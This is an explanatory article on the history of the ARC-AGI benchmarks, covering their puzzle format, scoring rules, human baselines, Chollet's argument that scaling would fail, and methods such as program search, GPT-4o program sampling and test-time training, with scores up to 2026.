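# The ARC-AGI benchmarks from 2019 to 2026: predictions that scaling would fail, and the scores that followed

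## How an ARC puzzle works and how scores are kept

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first version with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Chollet found that people could solve most of the puzzles without practice, and he knew of no machine-learning method at the time that could tackle them.

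The benchmark was originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. That first version is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its two successors: ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), a harder set of puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), a set of games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, maintains all three and runs yearly contests.

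The ARC-AGI series became a test case for the forecast that larger models and more training data would not be enough for puzzles of this kind. Scores stayed low for five years and then climbed quickly. An experimental OpenAI model, o3-preview, reached 87% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page. Two years later, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 under one particular test set-up. Whether such scores refute the forecast depends on details that a percentage leaves out, such as which tasks the system faced, how many tries it had and how much the run cost.

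### The format, with a small example

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 starts with a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. Each cell has one of ten colours, and a grid can be any size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair, the input, into the second, the output. The solver studies the pairs, then gets a new input and has to build the whole output grid, including its height and width.

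In the data files the colours are the digits 0 to 9. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains this tiny example, in which 0 is the background:

```
              input     output

example 1      1 0       1 1
               0 0       1 1

example 2      0 0       4 4
               4 0       4 4

example 3      0 0       6 6
               6 0       6 6

test           0 0        ?
               0 8
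```

Every example input has one coloured cell, and every output is a grid of the same size filled with that colour. The answer is therefore a 2 by 2 grid of 8s. The examples contain no 8s and no coloured cell in the bottom right corner, so memorising them would not be enough to solve the puzzle.

Other rules fit the examples too. In all three, the coloured cell is in the left column, so "fill the grid with whatever colour appears in the left column" works every time. On the test input, that rule produces a grid of 0s, which is wrong. Most people would never consider it because the cell's position looks like an accident. A solver needs some similar sense of which features are accidental.

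Real tasks are harder, and *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) describes three of them. In one, the solver moves red and yellow objects into line with a blue one. In another, the solver counts the shapes on the grid and returns the most common. In the third, the solver colours the four quarters of a larger green shape, using a small square of four colours as a key.

A task counts as solved only if every cell of the answer is right, and a system's score is the share of tasks it solves. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) puts the number of possible answer grids at 10^900 (ten colours in each of 900 cells), so guessing is hopeless. Chollet's 2019 rules gave three tries per test input, to allow for slips and the occasional ambiguous task. The current rules give two, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

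### Core knowledge, and a new rule every time

The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, a small stock of notions that children acquire very early, typically before the age of four. *On the Measure of Intelligence* lists four groups:

- Objects. Touching cells of one colour form a thing, the thing persists when noise or another object covers part of it, and things can act on each other by contact.
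- Numbers. Solvers may have to count, compare, sort by size, or add and subtract, with quantities up to about ten.
- Geometry. This covers lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside a boundary.
- Goals. Some pairs look like the start and end of a deliberate action, such as a line taking an efficient route to a target around obstacles. Chollet thought this group useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.

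The restriction is meant to make the comparison between people and machines fair. A puzzle in written English would favour systems trained on a huge amount of English text and exclude people who do not read English. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* page adds that if developers can build task-specific knowledge into a system, its score reflects their cleverness rather than its own ability to learn.

The same worry explains why each task follows its own rule and why people made most of the tasks by hand. If one program had generated them all, a developer could reconstruct that program and solve every task with no general ability involved. Chollet wanted the test tasks to be new to the developer as well as to the machine, since a developer who knows the rules can write them into the code. But he conceded that a corpus of 1,000 tasks probably reuses some concepts, which leaves room for shortcuts.

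### Public, semi-private and private tasks

To keep tasks new, ARC Prize has to hide them, and it hides some more than others. The sizes below come from its ARC-AGI-1 and *ARC-AGI-2* pages.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 tasks | 1,000 tasks | Development, open to anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 tasks | 120 tasks | Self-testing, open to anyone |
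| Semi-private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | Official scores of commercial models |
| Private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | Final scores in the offline competition |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their owners' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks to a company to test its model. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires the company to retain none of the data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. ARC Prize never sends the private tasks to an outside company's model.

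Scores from different task sets are not interchangeable. The program that won the first ARC competition in 2020 solved 57.5% of a sample of 40 public training tasks but 21% of the competition's hidden tasks, according to Johnson and colleagues. Four years later, ARC Prize reran the winning approach, and *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports scores of 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one. With only 100 hidden tasks, the difference between 17% and 21% could easily be chance, but the difference between 39% and 17% is too large to be explained that way.

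ARC Prize did not know exactly why the public evaluation tasks were easier. It suggested that the sets were small and their difficulty uncalibrated, that developers had tuned their programs to the public examples, and that language models had been trained on solutions to the public tasks from GitHub. For ARC-AGI-2, it tested candidate tasks on more than 400 people and matched the three evaluation sets in difficulty, so that a system's scores on them should agree to within about one percentage point.

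Confusing the public and private task sets has led to at least one false claim of a record. In June 2024 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris announced that a method by Ryan Greenblatt, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had scored 51% on the ARC "test set", against a previous best of 34%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the 51% came from public tasks and the 34% from private ones.

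### Two contests with different budgets

Two ARC competitions have run side by side since 2024, and a headline about "the ARC record" can refer to either.

In one type of testing, ARC Prize runs commercial models through the same paid interface that other customers use and publishes the scores on its verified leaderboard. Under the current policy, a run may cost up to $10,000. In the other, teams enter their own systems on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Those systems run offline, which rules out the big commercial models. They also run on little hardware. In 2024, an entry got one P100, an older graphics processor, for at most 12 hours. Teams must publish their code to collect prize money.

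The hardware limit is deliberate. With a data centre, ARC Prize wrote in 2024, a developer could solve ARC-AGI-1 by trying out enormous numbers of candidate programs, and for Chollet that would not count as intelligence, because it spends resources instead of using information well. The two contests can yield quite different pictures of the same moment. In December 2025 the best offline entry on ARC-AGI-2 stood at 24%, for $0.20 a task, while the top verified commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, stood at 37.6% for $2.20, as ARC Prize reported. (The scores come from different hidden sets, but from sets with matched difficulty.)

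Much of the argument over these results is about where computing power is used. Pretraining scaling means improving a model before it is tested, by training it on more data with more computing power. Test-time compute is the computing power used to answer a particular question. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, so it can use a great deal of test-time compute on one puzzle. The amount varies widely. Chollet and colleagues found that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

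A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and passes on its actions. The verified tests on grid puzzles use a minimal harness. The model receives the task and returns a grid, by default without web search or the ability to run code. The games of ARC-AGI-3 need a harness that does more, because a model has to act many times in a row and remember what happened. In these games, the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by letting the model retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

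### The 85% threshold and how people score

To win the Grand Prize, an entry in the offline contest had to solve 85% of the private tasks within Kaggle's limits. The contest used ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and then ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page lists the same target for 2026. A commercial model that passes 85% on the semi-private set does not win the prize, though commentators often treat that score as the threshold for solving a version of the benchmark.

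At the launch in June 2024, the organisers presented the 85% target as the average human score on the public evaluation tasks. A day later, ARC Prize (2024) withdrew that claim, because the published research had tested people only on the easier training tasks, and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered going as high as 95% or 100%, but chose 85% partly because of the existing research and partly to allow for flaws in the benchmark.

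Johnson and colleagues at New York University recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person ten tasks from a pool of 40, with three attempts per task. Participants averaged 83.8% and took about three minutes per task. But the pool was fairly easy, because it came entirely from the training set and the researchers had left out tasks with an output grid larger than 15 by 15 cells.

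*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study from the same university, tested all 800 public tasks on 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers. Most workers received five tasks, so an average of ten to twelve people attempted each task. With three attempts per task, workers averaged 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number AI systems now get, they averaged 72.6% and 60.2%.

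These averages are less precise than they look. About a quarter of the participants given evaluation tasks quit before finishing, and the three-attempt average on those tasks could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how their missing answers are filled in. Pay hardly depended on success, since participants received $10 for taking part and at most a $1 bonus. Results also varied widely between people, with a third of the participants solving every evaluation task they tried and a sixth solving none. LeGris and colleagues describe the result as what a paid internet worker will typically do at that rate, not as a measure of human ability in general.

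To measure ability, they preferred to count the tasks that at least one person solved within three attempts, which came to 790 of the 800. Only about ten people tried each task, so the remaining ten may well be solvable too. When ARC Prize says, as it often does, that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles, it also means that at least one person solved each puzzle. For the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, this claim is based on two testers, who scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task.

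So "human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can mean roughly 60%, which is what the average online worker scored with two tries at each public evaluation task, or close to 100%, which is what the best of a small group scored. The 85% threshold is between the two. Even specialists mix up the figures. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites H-ARC for an average of 77% on the public evaluation tasks, but that is close to H-ARC's result for the easier training tasks.

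## 2019 to 2023: why more training was expected to fail

The prediction that scaling would fail came from an argument about how to measure intelligence. In the late 2010s, AI laboratories advertised their progress by building systems that beat people at games. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that such victories are weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can build a system that plays just as well without being intelligent.

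### Skill that a developer can buy

Chollet argued that playing chess well suggests intelligence in a person but not in a machine. A strong human player must have learned the game, and the abilities used to learn it would help with many other things. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 because of its engineers' intelligence, not its own. Neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games.

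Chollet argued that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. To illustrate skill from data alone, he imagined a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited samples, the table could play any video game well while barely generalizing. As a real example, he cited OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

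A skill score therefore means little unless we know how much knowledge and practice went into it. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so by his definition a system that needs more knowledge or practice to reach the same skill is less intelligent. He offered this as a useful definition, not the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. The forecast about scaling could hold even if that doubt is right, because it needs only the narrower claim that skill gained from data does not carry over to new tasks.

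### The formula, with small numbers

Chollet also gave the definition a mathematical form. The full formula averages over many tasks, weights each by how much we value it, and allows for different courses of training. For a single task and a single course of training, it comes down to this:

```
                  skill × generalization difficulty
intelligence  =  -----------------------------------
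                        priors + experience
```

The yardstick for the last three terms is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up step by step. If a slow learner fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, it counts again. Repeating what a fast learner already knows adds nothing.
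- Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if we had both the system's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

Chollet illustrates the generalization difficulty term with labelled points on a line. If −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", the shortest rule that fits is "true above zero". That rule fails on a third point, −0.1, which is "true". When the shortest rule that fits the training data also works in the test, generalization difficulty is zero, and so is the intelligence score.

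Now suppose that the shortest good program for some task is 100 bits long, and that three systems reach the same skill, which we can set to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Hand-coded program | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.1 |

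The two learners and the hand-coded program would tie on a leaderboard that shows only skill. Both learners start with 20 of the 100 bits, and the training examples contain another 30, so a system can reach the remaining 50 only by generalizing. The fast learner learns those 30 bits the first time it sees them, while the slow learner needs so much repetition that its total comes to 80. The hand-coded program starts with 90 bits, which lower its score both by raising the bottom of the fraction and by leaving only 10 bits to generalize over.

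Nobody can calculate the formula's real values, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. ARC-AGI-1 doesn't use the formula. Its score measures only skill, and the restrictions on the puzzles are there to keep priors and experience constant. Chollet listed as one of the benchmark's weaknesses that it has no measure of generalization difficulty. He also conceded that nobody had yet shown that a high score predicts success at anything else.

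The formula does not include computing power, so a system that used an entire data centre to study three examples would not score lower for it. Chollet mentioned that efficiency in computation, time and energy could be added, but in 2019 he thought efficiency with information was the most useful to pursue.

### Where deep learning stood

The paper sorts systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can cope with:

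- **No generalization.** A tic-tac-toe program that has worked through every position never meets anything new.
- **Local generalization.** The system handles new cases of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many others.
- **Broad generalization.** The system copes with a wide category of tasks, including situations that its makers could not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
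- **Extreme generalization.** The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything earlier. Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to test broad generalization. He placed deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, one level lower. He called the deep learning models of the day "local-generalization systems, conceptually similar to a locality-sensitive hashtable", which is a kind of lookup table. Such a system needs a dense sample of the situations it will face, but an ARC task supplies only about three examples.

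Chollet argued that adding more data to a local-generalization system "will not lead to generalization beyond the data the system has seen". He also wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, ARC "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique".

Chollet limited his claim to "existing" methods. He wrote that methods derived from deep learning might one day prove "capable of stronger forms of generalization", and asked only that people demonstrate this with stronger evidence than high skill at a game. He did not claim that a system that solved ARC would be a complete general intelligence, but he expected it to be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He added that these claims were "highly speculative and may well prove fully incorrect", especially if ARC turned out to be solvable by shortcuts that don't require intelligence.

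### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about ARC often run together three forecasts, and each would take different evidence to refute.

*More pretraining alone will fail.* On this view, a model that does no extra work on each test task will not solve the puzzles, however large it is and however much data it was trained on. A very large model that scored well without that work would prove this wrong. In 2019, Chollet's remark about adding data came closest to this view, although his main examples were game-playing systems. The explicit version came later. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that ARC-AGI-1 withstood pretraining scaling because language models without adaptation at test time can only memorise patterns and interpolate between them.

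The prediction that deep learning will fail covers every neural network, whatever it does at test time, so a single success would refute it. Chollet explicitly left open the possibility that a neural network would succeed.

Chollet recommended program synthesis for ARC but did not prove that it was necessary. Program synthesis means searching for a short program that turns every example input into its output. If it were necessary, no system could succeed by producing the answer grid directly. Chollet wrote that ARC is "perhaps best understood as a program synthesis benchmark", and that a solver "may" take that form. He sketched a solver that would hold core knowledge as a library of basic operations, combine them into candidate programs, reuse pieces that had worked before and pick the most plausible candidates. He made his strongest recommendation about the library, which he believed to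 be "critical to general AI progress".

OpenAI's o3 showed in December 2024 why the distinction matters, because it is a neural network that also uses a lot of computing power at test time.

### Brute-force search, 2020 to 2023

The first public contest ran on Kaggle in 2020, with 913 teams and $20,000 in prizes. The organisers said they were confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 hidden tasks, according to Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", just passed that mark with 20.6%, but no deep-learning entry scored above 1%.

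Wind's program used no machine learning. Mikel Bober-Irizar and Soumya Banerjee explain how it worked in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*. Wind wrote 42 operations on grids, such as cropping, recolouring and filling the inside of a shape. Counting variants (erasing red and erasing blue are two variants of one operation), there were 142. For each task the program then did the following:

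1. It applied every operation to all the input grids at once, including the test input, and stored the results.
2. It applied the operations again to those results, up to four deep, and merged duplicates. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice, for instance, leads back to the start.
3. It compared the stored results with the example outputs. If a chain of operations reproduced every one, the program already had that chain's answer to the test.
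4. If nothing matched exactly, it laid partial results over one another like transparencies, each time choosing those that best matched the cells not yet explained.
5. It ranked the candidates, using a rule of thumb about complexity, and submitted the top three.

A chain of two operations would solve the puzzle in which one coloured cell fills its grid. The first crops the grid to the coloured cell, and the second stretches that cell to the original size. With 142 operations, there are about 400 million possible chains of four (142⁴), which a fast program can manage, and after merging, the store held at most about 10 million results. Every operation took one grid and returned one. Operations that combined grids freely would have vastly increased the number of chains, so the program overlaid grids only at the end.

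Most of the knowledge in this system came from Wind, who had developed its operations by solving 100 of the public evaluation tasks by hand. This helps explain why the program later solved 160 of the 400 tasks in that set, twice its rate on the hidden tasks. In the formula's terms, the program had large priors and learned almost nothing. Wind wrote that he did not feel the solution brought artificial general intelligence any closer. Chollet had half expected this, and had planned contests partly to expose shortcuts, because he reasoned that competitors would soon find any that existed.

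Extending the method was hard. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe three ways such a search can fail: the library cannot express the rule, the right program exists but time runs out, or the search finds a program that fits the examples but gives the wrong answer on the test. Adding operations to the library helps with the first problem but tends to worsen the other two.

Another option was to guide the search with a neural network, which is closer to what Chollet had sketched. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder, a system in which a network learns to predict which operations a task will need. With an hour of processor time per task, it solved 70 of the 400 public training tasks and 18 of the 400 evaluation tasks. In a separate, shorter test, the network's guidance almost doubled the number of training tasks solved. But Wind's program solved 209 of the training tasks and 160 of the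 evaluation tasks, so hand-written knowledge still worked better than learned guidance.

Lab42, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Davos, ran two more contests with Chollet, the 2022 and 2023 "ARCathons", each with $100,000 in prizes. Program search remained the dominant approach. For example, a Vanderbilt University entry that tied for fourth place in 2022 searched for programs in a language built for visual reasoning. By early 2024 the record had risen to only about a third of the hidden tasks.

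### The first language models

In the same years language models grew enormously, so they offered a direct test of the forecast about pretraining. The original GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when researchers simply gave it the puzzles and asked for answers. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee later tested eight models in a similar way, writing each grid as rows of digits. The models did not write out any reasoning first. These are the results for five of them, in tasks solved out of 400:

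| Model | Training tasks, one try | Training tasks, three tries | Evaluation tasks, one try | Evaluation tasks, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 18 | 37 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22 | 40 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 59 | 85 | 15 | 32 |

At best, GPT-4 solved 32 of the 400 evaluation tasks, or 8%. That was poor for a model that could write essays and working code, and it fitted Chollet's account well.

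The results by model size gave less support to the prediction that scaling would fail. Of the two LLaMA models tested, both from Meta and trained in similar ways, the one with about ten times as many parameters solved more than twice as many training tasks on the first try. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee concluded that even larger models could continue to improve.

Some of the improvement may have come from the published solutions on GitHub. When ARC Prize tested newer models in 2024, GPT-4o scored 9% on the public evaluation set and 5% on the semi-private one, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure memorisation. GPT-4o hardly improved on GPT-4's 8%, though the teams testing the two models used different prompts.

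ARC Prize explained such scores in October 2024 by arguing that there is no easy way to "cram" for ARC, whereas deep learning works by adding more and more training examples. The results up to 2023 were consistent with that, but they could not show whether more training would never work or had not worked yet. Better evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which reported that, as of March 2026, the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without adaptation at test time.

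### Could the models see the puzzles?

The low scores may also have come from the way models received the puzzles. *EasyARC* (2025) notes that people solve ARC puzzles mainly by sight, while language models usually receive them as text. If a model reads a 30 by 30 grid one cell at a time, each cell arrives about 30 steps after the one directly above it. A vertical line, which a person sees at once, becomes digits scattered through a long string. The problem was worse with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the software that cuts text into tokens could merge neighbouring digits into one token, so that tokens no longer matched cells. A model might be able to infer a puzzle's rule and still fail because it did not reconstruct the grid from the text.

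Some of the evidence comes from changing the orientation of the grids. For the three-try scores above, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave the models rotated and transposed versions of each task, and GPT-4 went from solving 15 evaluation tasks to solving 32. Orientation should make little difference to a solver that saw the whole picture. But GPT-4 also had three guesses instead of one, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the new orientations.

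Showing the model an image, the obvious remedy, did not work at the time. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to copy a few grids, none larger than 10 by 10, from an image into digits. It got the size right about half the time and copied none of the grids correctly. A model that cannot transcribe a puzzle has no real chance of solving it from the picture, so its failures on images are very weak evidence about how well it reasons.

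*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) is the most direct attempt to separate perception from reasoning. The researchers used models that accept images and split the work into a stage for each ability. When a strong model handled perception and a weak model handled reasoning, the pair did almost as well as the strong model alone, and much better than the weak model alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception errors. This is good evidence that a visual puzzle can be mostly a test of perception. However, the puzzles came from three similar collections (Mini-ARC, ACRE and Bongard-LOGO) and the models saw pictures, so the results do not show how often GPT-4 misread a grid of digits.

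The designers' argument rests mostly on the format. A grid is already a table of symbols, so a solver needs no camera or shape detector. Vahdati and colleagues describe the small grids and ten colours as a way to minimise perceptual difficulty. The ARC Prize Foundation attributes the failure of plain language models to memorisation, not perception.

This answers only part of the objection. Chollet's list of core knowledge includes the ability to parse a grid into objects, and he acknowledges in his paper that a system without the assumed priors is at a disadvantage. A text model that cannot find the objects in a string of digits lacks one of those priors. By the paper's own standards, its low score could reflect missing priors as much as an inability to learn.

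Later results weaken but do not remove the objection. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated by reasoning models, and Vahdati and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored above 96%. ARC Prize gave that model the puzzles as arrays of integers, so text input did not rule out a high score. But the model may also be much better than GPT-4 at reading a grid from digits, and its score does not show how much of the improvement came from that.

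## 2024: a million-dollar prize and models that train during the test

By 2024, ARC-AGI-1 had remained unsolved through several generations of language models, but few AI researchers had heard of it. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, looked up the scores expecting language models to have caught up, as they had on other tests, and was shocked at how little had changed. On 11 June 2024 he and Chollet launched ARC Prize, with a little over $1 million in prize money. They offered $500,000 to the first team to reach 85%, which they expected to take years, and smaller yearly prizes for the best scores and papers in the meantime.

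### The claim that progress had stalled

ARC Prize wrote at the top of its home page: "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition. The organisers defined it as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems, and rejected a common definition, a system that can do most economically valuable work. They thought language models were a dead end by their standard, because the models had been trained on vast amounts of data and still could not adapt to simple problems outside it.

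Chollet also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that OpenAI had probably set AGI back by five to ten years. He said excitement over its models had drawn people and money away from other AI research, and that the company had led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best work. The contest's open-source rule was meant to counter that secrecy.

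In the same interview, Chollet described a language model as a big "interpolative memory". Given a school maths problem, it finds a stored solution template and fills in the new numbers. A bigger model has more templates and so more skill, but he did not think it was more intelligent. He cared about reasoning that builds a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones. He gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models, he said, could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, even though all shifts are equally easy for anyone who knows the general method.

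Patel raised several objections, including that the models might be bad at ARC because they received the grids as strings of digits. Chollet replied that a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on some ARC tasks does fine on small variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids. This is better evidence that models can read the grids than the simplicity of the format is, though a model could still misread a kind of grid that it had not trained on.

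Patel then brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after receiving a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Patel complained that Chollet was calling a skill "memorization" in a model when he would call the same skill learning in a child. The complaint has some force, because if any success can be explained by an unseen template, success at ordinary tasks can never count against Chollet's view. Chollet did say he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts to something truly new relative to its training data.

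The disagreement that mattered most for the later scores was over how hard it would be to get large pretrained models to do more work at test time. Patel said that many believers in scaling agreed with Chollet that this was necessary, but saw it as a fairly straightforward addition. Chollet answered, "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything." He thought that scaling up the memory was the easy part and that nobody yet knew how to build the rest.

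In *The ARC Prize*, an interview with Knoop, the host of The Cognitive Revolution said he had to "respectfully disagree" with anyone who thought progress toward AGI had stalled.

### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

The first big challenge to the organisers came within days, from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He had heard about the benchmark through a colleague who had talked to Patel, and spent about six days getting OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve the puzzles by writing programs. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes the method.

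For each puzzle, Greenblatt gave the model the grids as images and in several text formats, including a list of the cells that differed between input and output. The prompt also contained a few puzzles with reasoning he had written by hand. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle, reasoning about the rule before each one. Greenblatt ran every program on the example inputs, took the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each had produced, and asked for corrections, which gave about 3,000 more programs. He chose the answer to the test by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

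He measured this on 100 tasks from the public evaluation set and got 50% with three guesses per test input, or 48% with two. On 100 of the easier training tasks, he got 72% with three guesses. His intermediate results on the evaluation tasks show where the points came from:

| Method | Programs per puzzle | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
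| Four prompts plus corrections | about 8,200 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. Greenblatt estimated that the best prompt would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without the correction step, and that his full method would need about two million to reach 70%.

GPT-4o could have seen the solutions to the public tasks on GitHub. ARC Prize then ran a version of the method on its semi-private tasks. That version scored 43% on them and 42% on the public tasks, so leaked solutions cannot explain much of the result. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same semi-private tasks when answering directly.

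Greenblatt thought the result contradicted Chollet's claim that language models learn nothing at test time. He argued that nobody could solve these puzzles by picking from a few thousand random Python programs, because almost none would be close to the right rule. GPT-4o's programs must therefore have been close already, he reasoned, which was only possible if the model had learned something from the examples in the prompt. He granted that it learned far less well than a person, or he would not have needed thousands of attempts. He concluded that "Progress has not stalled" and expected ARC-AGI to be one of many benchmarks that scale would solve.

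The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Greenblatt used the same pretrained model throughout, so the jump from 5% to 43% came from the prompts, the sampling and the filter. He estimated that he used over 1,000 times as much computing power per puzzle as earlier entries. His method also closely resembled what Chollet had recommended. Chollet had told Patel that the winning approach would use deep learning to guide a search over programs, and that letting a language model run code was legitimate. But the result did weaken Chollet's description of the models as systems that only fetch stored programs.

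### Training on the puzzle itself

Jack Cole, of a team called MindsAI, was already ahead on the private tasks with another method. He had reached about 35% with a language model of only 240 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the commercial models. During the test, his software fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each puzzle, using that puzzle's examples. Chollet told Patel that without this step such a model would get 1 or 2%.

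This is test-time training. A puzzle comes with only about three examples, so the difficulty is getting enough practice material out of them. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, studied the method in detail. Their version works like this:

1. Before the test, fine-tune a language model on a large number of artificial puzzles, so that it is familiar with the format.
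2. For a new puzzle, hide the output of one example and treat it as a test question, with the other examples as the demonstration. Three examples give three practice puzzles, and changing the order of the demonstrations gives more.
3. Rotate, flip and recolour the practice puzzles, up to a limit of 250.
4. Train the model briefly on them. The training changes only a small add-on to the network, called an adapter, and each puzzle gets its own.
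5. Give the adapted model several rotated and flipped versions of the real test question, and turn its answers back to the original orientation.
6. Take a vote. The three most common answers from each kind of transformation go into a final round, and the top two of that round are the two permitted tries.

In the small puzzle, the coloured cell is in the left column in every example. The rule "use the colour in the left column" fits those examples but gives wrong answers on the flipped practice puzzles. "Use the colour of the one coloured cell" works on all of them, so training pushes the model towards that rule. Whoever designs the transformations is in effect giving the model a piece of core knowledge, that left and right are usually interchangeable.

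Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 80 public evaluation tasks, using a model with one billion parameters. Test-time training raised its accuracy about sixfold, from 5% to 29%. They then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Fall in accuracy, relative to the full method |
|---|---|
| No rotated, flipped or recoloured practice puzzles | 55% |
| Train on single input-output pairs, not whole practice puzzles | 38% |
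| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 24% |
| Train only on the final answer, not on the demonstration outputs too | about 10% |

The shared adapter probably did worse because all ARC puzzles look alike to the model but follow different rules, so training on one interferes with another. With only 80 tasks, the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

Test-time training raised the score of a model with eight billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation tasks. The 18.3% is relevant to the argument about scaling because the model had already been trained on artificial puzzles, and with that training alone it reached less than half of its final score. Bigger models did better before test-time training, but afterwards the models with one and three billion parameters scored the same.

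The method also helped outside ARC, though much less. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, it raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%.

In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), MindsAI reported that on the private tasks, transforming each puzzle and voting on the answers raised accuracy 2.6-fold, and training on each puzzle raised it a further threefold.

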